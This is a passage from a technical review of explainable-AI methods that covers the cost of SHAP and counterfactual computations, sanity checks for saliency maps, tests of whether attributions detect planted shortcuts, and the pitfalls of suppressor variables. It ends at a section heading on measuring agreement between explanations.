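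In this example, it is hard to find any input with the desired output. A bank seldom has that problem, since every approved applicant in its files is a valid counterfactual, though perhaps a distant one. A 2018 result by Weng and colleagues, which Artelt and colleagues cite, concerns only how close the counterfactual is. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for a ReLU network with n neurons can guarantee a change less than about ln n times the smallest one. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about seven.

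### What worst-case proofs leave open

All these proofs concern the worst case. They rely on models built to encode a puzzle, and a model trained on loan records may be far more regular. Artelt and colleagues call for research on average cases and point out that searches often return useful counterfactuals even when they miss the nearest one.

Most of the counterfactual proofs also assume yes-or-no features, and the complexity can change when features are continuous. For nearest-neighbour models, finding the closest counterfactual is NP-complete with yes-or-no features. With continuous features, it takes polynomial time if distance is measured in a straight line, but it is NP-complete if distance is the sum of absolute changes. For general models with continuous features, people mostly use gradient searches, and there is no proof of how close those searches come to the nearest counterfactual.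 Nobody has published complexity results for causal recourse.

### Kernel SHAP and sampling error

Kernel SHAP avoids enumeration by sampling subsets. With 2,000 subsets, 100 baseline rows and one millisecond per model run, an explanation takes 200 seconds instead of 29 hours. The error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. For the related method of averaging over M random orders of the features, Sarpong and Commey give a variance proportional to 1/M, so halving the typical error requires four times as many orders.

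Replacing the 100 baseline rows with one average row reduces the computation by a factor of 100, but the analyst is then estimating single-baseline SHAP instead of interventional SHAP. The two agree for a linear model but can differ for others.

A better choice of subsets reduces the error without extra model runs. Kernel SHAP's weights favour very small and very large subsets. With 20 features, the subsets of size 1 together have about five times the weight of those of size 10. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) proposes drawing every size equally often and choosing a random subset of that size. The number of model runs this method, Leverage SHAP, needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. In the paper's experiments, it was more accurate than Kernel SHAP. The paper's accuracy guarantee covers the overall fit of the regression,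 so it does not limit the relative error of each attribution.

Testing such estimators requires exact values, which were previously available only for networks with few features. Boetius and colleagues computed exact values for larger networks and confirmed that Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP on those as well. They also increased Kernel SHAP's sample until it filled the GPU's memory and ran it 100 times on each of three datasets. Each set of 100 runs took between 123 and 351 seconds, or roughly 1 to 4 seconds per run, but no run matched the accuracy of the exact method. A single run also doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

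### Exact values for neural networks

VeriSHAP, the exact method that Boetius and colleagues used, bounds how much a feature can add to any subset in a whole group of subsets at once. It starts with all the subsets in one group and calculates a lower and an upper bound by passing ranges of values, instead of single numbers, through the network's layers. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits the group into subsets that contain some other feature and subsets that don't, and bounds each half separately. It then multiplies each group's bounds by the group's share of the Shapley weight and adds the results to get guaranteed bounds on the attribution. A group needs no more splitting once its two bounds are equal. For a linear model this happens at the first step, because a feature adds the same amount to every subset.

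The table gives median times for networks trained on standard tabular datasets, with 100 baseline rows. "Within 10%" means that the true attribution is guaranteed to differ from the midpoint of the bounds by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means that the method ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit.

| Dataset | Subsets | Enumeration | VeriSHAP within 10% | VeriSHAP within 1% | VeriSHAP exact |
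|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2²⁰ | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Auto | 2²⁵ | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 2³⁰ | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Sonar | 2⁶⁰ | – | 13 s | – | – |

The number of subsets predicts running time poorly. The Sonar network took less time than the German credit network to get within 10%, although it has about a trillion times as many subsets. For three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, VeriSHAP could not compute tight bounds. Running time also depends on the type of network. On a mushroom dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for one with smoothly curved tanh units, which are harder to bound tightly.

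Boetius and colleagues also used VeriSHAP to explain an image classifier for handwritten digits, with an all-zero baseline. They grouped the pixels into an 8 × 8 grid of patches to reduce the number of features, which still left 2⁶⁴ subsets. Computing the exact values took 34 seconds, and a recognisable pattern had emerged after 25. The computation was feasible because the output stayed constant over many large groups of subsets. Because the pixels were grouped, the attributions cannot show which pixels within a patch mattered.

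Integrated Gradients takes much less computation for images, usually no more than a few hundred gradient calculations, but it does not compute Shapley values.

### How TreeSHAP uses the structure of a tree

For decision trees, exact values can be computed quickly, even for millions of cases. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives an example with a patient aged 35 who has a sugar level of 60 and a cholesterol level of 200. The baseline is age 60, sugar 80 and cholesterol 180. One leaf of the tree adds 4 to the output if age is below 55, sugar is at least 75 and cholesterol is below 210.

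The patient and the baseline both meet the cholesterol condition, but only the patient meets the age condition and only the baseline meets the sugar condition. The model therefore reaches this leaf exactly when age has the patient's value and sugar has the baseline's. If age is switched to the patient's value first, this adds 4, and switching sugar then removes the 4. If sugar is switched first, neither switch changes anything. Averaged over the two orders, the leaf contributes +2 to age, −2 to sugar and 0 to cholesterol. A program can add up such contributions over all leaves and trees without listing subsets of the features.

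With a set of baseline rows, the original algorithm repeats this for every pair of a case and a baseline row. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) reports that on a large fraud-detection dataset this takes the standard shap package several days, even with shallow trees. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, records which of a leaf's conditions each row meets and processes rows with the same pattern together. Its running time grows with the number of cases plus the number of baseline rows, instead of their product. For 3 million cases, 5 million baseline rows and 127 features, Woodelf took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a GPU, while the fastest earlier method on any hardware took 44 minutes.

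These times are for a large batch, and the program does much of its work only once per batch. A single applicant would therefore wait longer for an explanation than the average of 54 microseconds per case (162 seconds divided by 3 million cases).

Woodelf is slow for deep trees because a path with D conditions has up to 2^D patterns. As the trees in the fraud test got deeper, Woodelf's running time rose from 12 seconds to 84 seconds and then to 58 minutes. *WOODELF-HD* introduces a version for deep trees that was 33 times as fast as the best earlier method at a depth of 12 and 162 times as fast at a depth of 15.

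### A faster rule with a different meaning

Another way to save time is to do without baseline rows. A decision tree can store how many training examples went each way at every split. When a feature is unknown, path-dependent TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by these counts. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) report in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that this is the most widely used variant of SHAP for trees because it is efficient, but that it can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

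A small example shows how. A model returns 1 if two yes-or-no features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Of ten training records, three have both features at 1, three have only the first, one has only the second and three have neither. The tree can test either feature first, and its predictions are the same in both versions. For a case with both features at 1, the average output is 0.3 with nothing known and 1 with everything known. The other values are as follows:

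| Value function | First known | Second known | Attribution of first | Attribution of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, first feature tested first | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Path-dependent, second feature tested first | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.525 |
| Interventional | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.475 |

In each version of the tree, one of the two middle values comes from the interventional rule and the other from the conditional rule. Which value comes from which rule depends on the order of the tests, so path-dependent attributions partly reflect how training happened to arrange the tree. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing exact conditional values for trees from recorded data is #P-hard, so no change to the path-dependent algorithm can make it compute them in polynomial time.

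The original path-dependent algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to

cases × trees × leaves per tree × depth²

For one case and 1,000 trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, the product trees × leaves × depth² is about 2.3 million. GPUTreeSHAP does the same calculation on a GPU. FastTreeSHAP v2 replaces depth² with depth, but its preparation time grows exponentially with depth. Linear TreeSHAP also removes a factor of depth, but it is numerically unstable, so rounding errors can make its results inaccurate.

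Quadrature-TreeSHAP almost entirely removes the dependence on tree depth. It uses another way of writing the Shapley value. If every other feature is known with probability p, learning feature i changes the output by some average amount, and the Shapley value is the average of this effect as p goes from 0 to 1. In the two-feature AND rule with a baseline of 0, learning one feature matters only if the other is known, so the effect is p and its average is 0.5. For a tree, the effect is a polynomial in p, so a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the average exactly. Wettenstein and colleagues use eight points, which is exact if no path through the tree tests more than 16 different features. For longer paths, they found that the error was no larger than ordinary rounding error.

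On 12 benchmark models built with XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, their method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU and 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeSHAP on a GPU. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version into the program, and the shap package uses it automatically for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models. The speedup doesn't reduce accuracy, but the explanations still depend on how the tree is arranged.

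*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a further speedup over Quadrature-TreeSHAP. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, it was faster in 17 of 18 combinations of tree model and batch size, by a factor of 5.46 on average. The largest speedup, a factor of 62, was for a single tree with 16,384 leaves and a batch of ten cases. Unlike many benchmarks, these timings cover the complete explanation call, including overhead.

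### Learned explainers

When a company needs many explanations of the same model, it can train another model to produce them. FastSHAP (Jethani et al., 2022) trains a neural network to predict SHAP values, so explaining a new case takes one run of that network. Most of the computation then happens before the first explanation. If training takes 10 million runs of the original model and Kernel SHAP would take 200,000 per case, training the network saves computation after 50 cases. The company has to train the network again whenever it retrains the original model.

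A learned explainer also makes errors, and users can't reduce them for a particular case by running it longer, as they can with a sampling method. It may do badly on cases unlike its training data, and these are often the cases people most want explained. Boetius and colleagues include FastSHAP among the methods that provide only approximations, which can be inaccurate for highly non-linear models or strong interactions between features.

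Some analysts instead train a tree ensemble to imitate a more complex model and apply TreeSHAP to the imitation. Wettenstein and colleagues mention several recent examples. Even if the SHAP values are exact for the imitation, they can be wrong for the original wherever the two models differ.

### Speed and quality of counterfactual searches

Counterfactual searches span a similar range of computing times. A gradient search changes all the features together, using one calculation of derivatives per step, so a few thousand steps are often practical. A genetic search explores more widely but has to score a whole population of candidates in every round. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, describe genetic searches as generally less efficient and less precise than gradient searches.

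Integer programming translates the model and any restrictions on the changes into linear inequalities, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then find the nearest counterfactual and prove that no nearer one exists. This works for trees, tree ensembles and ReLU networks, whose outputs consist of constant or straight-line pieces, but the hardness results mean that the solving time can grow exponentially with the model's size. A learned generator, once trained, needs only one run to propose a counterfactual, but the proposal may not be the nearest one and may not even change the decision.

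Sanderson and colleagues compared four searches on a neural network trained on 690 credit applications with 14 features. DiCE is a widely used method that aims for a diverse set of counterfactuals, and CARE is a genetic search. GradCFA, their own method, is a gradient search that also rewards plausibility, diversity and few changes. Lower values are better in the first three columns of results, and higher values in the last two:

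| Search | Distance from applicant | Share of features changed | Distance from real cases | Diversity | Model's confidence in new decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| DiCE | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CARE | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GradCFA | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Wachter and colleagues' method made the smallest changes, but its counterfactuals were the least like real cases and only just crossed the decision threshold. The genetic search changed more than half of the features. GradCFA has the best values in the last three columns, though the comparison favours it somewhat because Sanderson and colleagues tuned its settings on the test cases.

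Part of GradCFA's advantage comes from extra computation. When a search ends with a poor result, the program adds random noise to the features it changed and searches again. Without these restarts, the share of features changed rose from 0.18 to 0.27 and the distance from real cases rose from 0.37 to 0.51. Sanderson and colleagues say the running time is proportional to n³ + μn, where n is the number of counterfactuals requested and μ is the maximum number of steps. The cubic term comes from the diversity measure, which compares every counterfactual with every other. Since the algorithm recalculates that measure at every step, μn³ would be more realistic. The formula also leaves out the size of the dataset, although the plausibility measure has to find the real cases closest to each candidate. Neither omission matters much for five counterfactuals and 690 applications, but a bank with millions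 of records would need an efficient way to search them at every step, or would have to search only a sample.

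## Tests of explanations against known answers

VeriSHAP can compute some networks' SHAP values exactly, but a correct result from SHAP's formula doesn't establish that the network relied on the high-scoring features. For a network trained on ordinary data, nobody knows which features it relied on, so researchers construct cases in which they know at least part of the answer beforehand. They scramble a trained network, plant a clue that it has to use, or generate a table of data from a formula.

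### Scrambled networks

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. After the last step, the network retained nothing from its training, so a map that still looked the same could not have shown what the network had learned.

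The results differed sharply between methods:

| Method | How it works | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative for each pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Takes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the ReLU units | Hardly any change |
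| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps | Hardly any change |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | Multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline | Outline stayed visible, but the signs were scrambled |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a handwritten 0 looks like, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

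These maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model. A network with a single layer of small filters helps explain why. Its gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLU units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient changes only at edges, even when the filters are random. The reason is simpler for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, which always gives black pixels a score of zero. A white digit on a black background therefore stays visible whatever the weights are.

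Whether Integrated Gradients passes the weight-randomisation test depends on whether its scores keep their signs. When the scores are ranked by absolute value, the maps before and after randomisation remain similar, but with signs included, their rank correlation falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same early drop and reported that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

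### Objections to the scrambling test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine the result of comparing maps from a trained network and a random one. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, both networks might respond to the digit, and correct maps for both would highlight it. The similarity between the maps would then not be evidence against the method.

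They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, each picture contained a digit and a geometric shape, and one network had to name the digit and another the shape. A third joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in these tasks, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The evidence is mainly example maps, which prove that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it does so reliably. Since the plain gradient also passed the revised test, the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

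Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in how the randomization test measures similarity. A common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch and depends on how their values vary together. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would produce maps with almost no similarity, so it would pass with a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps explain their good results.

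Randomisation also leaves part of a network's behaviour intact. Many image networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. If one signal is ten times as strong as another and both pass through normally distributed random weights, the weaker one makes the larger contribution about 6% of the time. An accurate attribution map should therefore stay partly the same.

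To compare the randomisation test with another standard, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image in turn and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation identified regions that affected the output more than those chosen by the gradient or Integrated Gradients, even though they had done worse on the randomisation test. Blurring is also an imperfect test, because it produces unusual images and its results depend on how the blurring is done.

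Binder and colleagues accept the original idea but recommend using it only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map. They suggest refining it by leaving out both the inputs that the unscrambled layers ignore and the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. These refinements are hard to define for networks in general.

Researchers still use the test to support stronger claims. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps and reports little similarity between the maps from before and after its layers are randomised. The paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". On Binder and colleagues' argument, the result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the model's weights.

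### A clue the network had to use

A harder test is whether an attribution finds a feature that the network certainly relied on. Adding a watermark to every picture in one class does not guarantee that the network relies on the watermark, because it may classify the pictures well without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) finds this flaw in earlier tests. In one experiment on telling dogs from birds, the background matched the label perfectly, so the network was assumed to use it. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it could reach high accuracy from the animal alone. They make a similar objection to Yang's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), which used models with supposedly known priorities to identify methods that credit the wrong features.

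They solved this by making the original picture useless for predicting the label. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and assigned each photograph one of two labels at random, with equal probability. They then altered every photograph with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark. Because the labels were random, a network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of 50%, so one that scores above 95% must be using the alteration.

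A network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative label. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to the area where a watermark would be, as well as to the watermark itself. Almost all attribution should fall inside the altered area.

In one test, researchers trained 100 networks using five kinds of image alteration: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of the five attribution methods tested, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM and LIME. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution in altered areas that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have placed 40%. SHAP therefore gave a pixel inside the altered area about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it. The remaining 31% of its attribution went to pixels that could not have helped the networks classify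 the images.

The methods' performance depended heavily on the alteration. They often found a watermark when it was present, but were worse at showing that a network had relied on its absence. SHAP was also better at finding large, obvious watermarks than faint ones, which people most need help finding.

Another experiment kept some of the connection between birds and labels. Suppose 80% of the labels remain correct and the network reaches 100% accuracy. Shapley's formula can then divide the 50-point gain over guessing between the bird and the watermark. If the watermark comes first, it adds 50 percentage points. If it comes after the bird, it adds at least 20, because the bird alone allows at most 80% accuracy. The average is at least 35 points, so the watermark should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell, as expected, when more labels were correct, but its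 attribution to the other alterations showed no such trend.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to beer reviews. They gave each review a random label and changed all its articles to "the" for one label and "a" for the other. The network reached more than 97% accuracy, so it had to be using the articles. They then examined its attention weights, which determine how much each position in the text contributes to the network's summary of the review. People often read these weights as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. One possible reason for the low figure is that this network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so attention to "beer" may carry information about the "the" before it. Even so, a reader looking for the words with the most attention would not have discovered the rule.

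These experiments test whether a method can find a decisive region. Bilodeau and colleagues instead tested whether a method can identify the effect of changing a single feature, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Zhou and colleagues knew which features to check, but an engineer checking a hospital's network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a network as relying on this shortcut if it assigned more than 85% of other images to that class once the shortcut was added to them. In a normal network, the figure was below 10%.

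The table gives results for networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag as the shortcut. The values are average SSIM scores, where a higher score means that two maps look more alike. Adebayo and colleagues count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Map matches the tag's location, network uses the tag | Map matches the tag's location, network ignores the tag | Maps of the two networks match on images without a tag |
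|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The methods highlight the tag when the network uses it, but also when the network ignores it. For dog breeds, the gradient map matched the tag's location slightly better in the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than in the one that used it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless someone also checks what happens when the tag is removed. With blurred backgrounds, all the methods did poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

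The last column covers the case of an engineer who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps give no warning of an unknown shortcut. The numbers are less conclusive, because on the researchers' own scale most of these maps were only weakly similar to the clean network's, so reliance on the tag had changed them. But the engineer has no clean network for comparison, and a difference in the map of an untagged image would not identify the tag as the cause.

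Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether such differences contain usable information. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their heatmaps alone. On simple drawings of shapes, the classifier correctly identified networks it had not seen before 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even with images that did not contain the shortcut, if they came from the affected class, scoring 84%, 90% and 86% respectively.

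Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier similarity scores are hard to interpret. A heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, where an ideal heatmap scored 1. Their own classifier was right only 51% of the time when given the noise. So heatmaps can contain information about an unsuspected shortcut, though often in a form that people can't see. But the classifier was trained on dozens of networks with exactly that shortcut, which the engineer doesn't have.

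Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The SmoothGrad median was still 3 when people were warned about possible shortcuts. The median fell to 2 only when people were both warned and shown results from TCAV. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept its user names, so it can help confirm a shortcut only if someone already suspects it.

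Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen method before using it on the real model. To do this, developers train another model that has to use a known feature of the kind they are worried about, then check that the method finds it.

### Synthetic tables

With tabular data, researchers can generate the outcome from a known formula and compare attributions with that formula. Cickovic and Serafino did this with 50,000 rows and 50 features in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They used two datasets, one with independent features and one whose features had a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which the post describes as typical of credit-risk data.

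On each dataset, they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network. They explained every model with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes as one feature varies. They ranked the features by importance and compared each ranking with the true weights, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the experiment 500 times.

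With independent features, agreement was close to 1. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. These drops are large, since swapping two adjacent features in a ranking of ten lowers the coefficient only to 0.988. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. But they compare the explanations with the weights that generated the data, and a trained model may use different ones. Suppose the outcome is 2A + B and the features A and B are always equal. A model that computes 3B predicts just as well as one that computes 2A + B. SHAP would correctly attribute the first model's predictions entirely to B, but it would fail the test because A has the larger weight in the formula that generated the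 data.

Linear regression gives a way to check how much this matters. With 50,000 rows, it should recover the true weights closely even if the features are correlated. Suppose that a feature and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and that the other features account for 80% of the feature's variance. The standard error of its weight is then

1 / √(50,000 × 0.2) = 0.01

Correlation between features cannot change the explanation of a linear model whose weights are correct. Interventional SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average. Permutation importance depends on the squared weight and the feature's variance. The slope of a partial dependence plot is the weight itself, and so is LIME's coefficient when LIME uses the features' original scales. If all features vary equally, these methods return the true ranking however strongly the features are correlated.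 A large drop for linear regression would therefore need another cause, such as features with unequal spreads or weights too close together to rank.

For the other three models, two causes are possible. Training may have shifted the model's reliance from one correlated feature to another, in which case the explanation may be accurate. Or the explanation method may have fed the model unrealistic combinations of values, as Kumar and colleagues feared, and so misdescribed it. The range of 0.3 to 0.8 covers all the models and methods, so it does not show which cause applies. Applying the methods directly to the formula that generated the data would help, because the model and the answer key would then be identical and any remaining error would come from the method.

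The simulation is still a warning for anyone who trains a model to find out what drives loan defaults, because they want the weights in the data and the rankings did not reliably provide them. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features and reporting one score per group, or testing how the model's output responds to planned changes in its inputs.

A smaller study had better results. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, checked whether global scores pick out the features that generated the outcome, so the known answer again comes from the data rather than the model. They used two measures based on Shapley's formula: Shapley effects, which divide up the model's output, and SAGE values, which divide up its accuracy. For gradient boosting with 200 examples of the rarer outcome per feature, both measures found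 all six relevant features most of the time, whereas average absolute SHAP values rarely did. With 100 examples per feature, none of the three measures had much success. The study used only four synthetic datasets and did not vary the correlation between features, the cause of the problems in the Bank of England simulation.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Users of these methods often treat explanations of a model as explanations of the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data. Some reported that a feature had a positive or negative effect on the outcome, and others ranked features by their importance to it. For example, papers used SHAP to infer which smartphone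 features customers prefer and what makes hotel guests satisfied. One recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

Such a conclusion requires the model to describe the world correctly and the explanation to describe the model correctly. High accuracy on new data does not guarantee the first, as the models 2A + B and 3B show.

Ragodos and colleagues trained models on data generated by a known linear formula, then compared SHAP and LIME scores with the true effects. The scores typically failed to match the true effects, sometimes even in sign, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. The mismatch occurred even when the features were independent and the model was accurate. For SHAP, part of the reason is that a score's sign depends on whether the feature is above or below its average. In the loan model, more income helps every applicant, but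 anyone who earns less than the average gets a negative score for income.

Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average recovered the exact weight in the loan model, and it improved the match here too. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also showed promise. Ragodos and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers to use SHAP and LIME only to suggest hypotheses, and to test those hypotheses by other means.

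### Features that help without being related to the outcome

Even a perfect explanation of a perfect model can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to use a patient's age to determine whether the pressure is too high, even though age is unrelated to the disease.

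To put numbers on this, suppose that the normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and that the risk of disease depends only on the excess:

score = pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age

Suppose also that the excess is unrelated to age, and that the average patient is 50 years old with a pressure of 125. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 145 has a score of 10, compared with an average of 0. Interventional SHAP gives pressure +20 and age −10. These values are correct for the model, because a higher age lowers the score at a given pressure. But a doctor who concluded that old age protects against the disease would be wrong, because age is unrelated to the disease in this population.

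Statisticians call age in this example a suppressor variable. It improves the prediction by removing an irrelevant influence from another feature, but it would be useless by itself. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what several methods do with one. In their setting, the outcome z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is z plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and the second is pure noise with standard deviation s₂. The two noises have a correlation of c. The best linear classifier has weights in the proportion

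w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor, which contains no information about the outcome, gets the slightly larger weight in absolute value. Any method that returns the weights of a linear model, including the gradient, will rank the suppressor first. Permutation importance, in the version Wilming and colleagues analyse, ranks the features correctly, with 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor, but the suppressor's value is still far from zero.

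Haufe and colleagues list both forms of SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and counterfactual explanations among the methods that can assign importance to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested methods on linear data and confirmed that many popular ones perform poorly when suppressors are present. Models built to be readable have the same problem, because people who see the weight of −0.5 on age can misread it in the same way.

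The usual check on an attribution removes the highest-scoring features and measures how much the predictions get worse. It does not catch the mistake of giving a suppressor a high score, because removing a suppressor does make the predictions worse. Passing is the right result if the purpose is to describe the model, since the model relies on the feature, and a developer who deleted age as irrelevant would damage the predictions.

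For other purposes, the distinction can reverse the conclusion. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex might suspect discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that the model could be using sex to remove its influence from another feature, such as a test score that differs between men and women for reasons unrelated to job performance. The attribution is the same in both cases, so the auditor can tell them apart only by knowing how the data arose.

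Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature credit only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. For a linear model, one way to do this is to score each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the blood-pressure example, the model's output is unrelated to age, so age gets zero. *PatternGAM* and *PatternLocal* extend this idea to non-linear models, and Haufe and colleagues report that both did better on benchmarks with non-linear data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also treats credit given to suppressors as an error to reduce.

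The requirement can exclude relevant features if each feature is judged separately. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant is independently present in half the population. The disease rate is 50% with or without the first variant, and the same is true of the second. Neither variant is associated with the disease by itself, so neither could get credit, although together they determine it completely. Scientists use complex models partly to find such combinations.

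### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

In medicine, experts can provide the correct answers. In a 2022 benchmark, Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps for chest X-rays with the areas radiologists had marked as diseased. The heatmaps located disease less accurately than radiologists did.

A heatmap can score low against the markings because either the explanation or the model is bad, and the score does not show which. Suppose a network recognises pneumonia by a hospital tag in the corner of the image. A faithful heatmap would highlight the tag, miss the lungs and score zero, even though it would reveal the network's shortcut. A poor heatmap of a network that does use the lungs could also score zero.

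A high score is also ambiguous. Guided backpropagation tends to trace the outlines in an image even after randomisation, so its heatmap could overlap with a sharply outlined tumour that the network ignored. Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which heatmaps emphasised visually striking features, whether these were related to the outcome, irrelevant to it or absent from the training data. Experts may also reject an accurate heatmap because they missed a pattern that the network correctly learned.

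Agreement with radiologists is still the right measure if the heatmap is meant to show a doctor where the disease is, because it is then used as a detector and the network's reasons don't matter. Agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if the network's reasons are known. Haufe and colleagues describe one step toward this, in which researchers add artificial lesions to brain scans. The lesions' locations are then certain, but the network could still be using something else in the scan unless nothing else predicts the label, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

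## Measured disagreement and instability

Most real decisions have no planted watermark or expert marking to check an explanation against, but it is still possible to explain the same decision more than once and compare the results. Agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are right, because two methods can share an error. If the explanations disagree, either they answer different questions or at least one is wrong.

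### How to measure agreement

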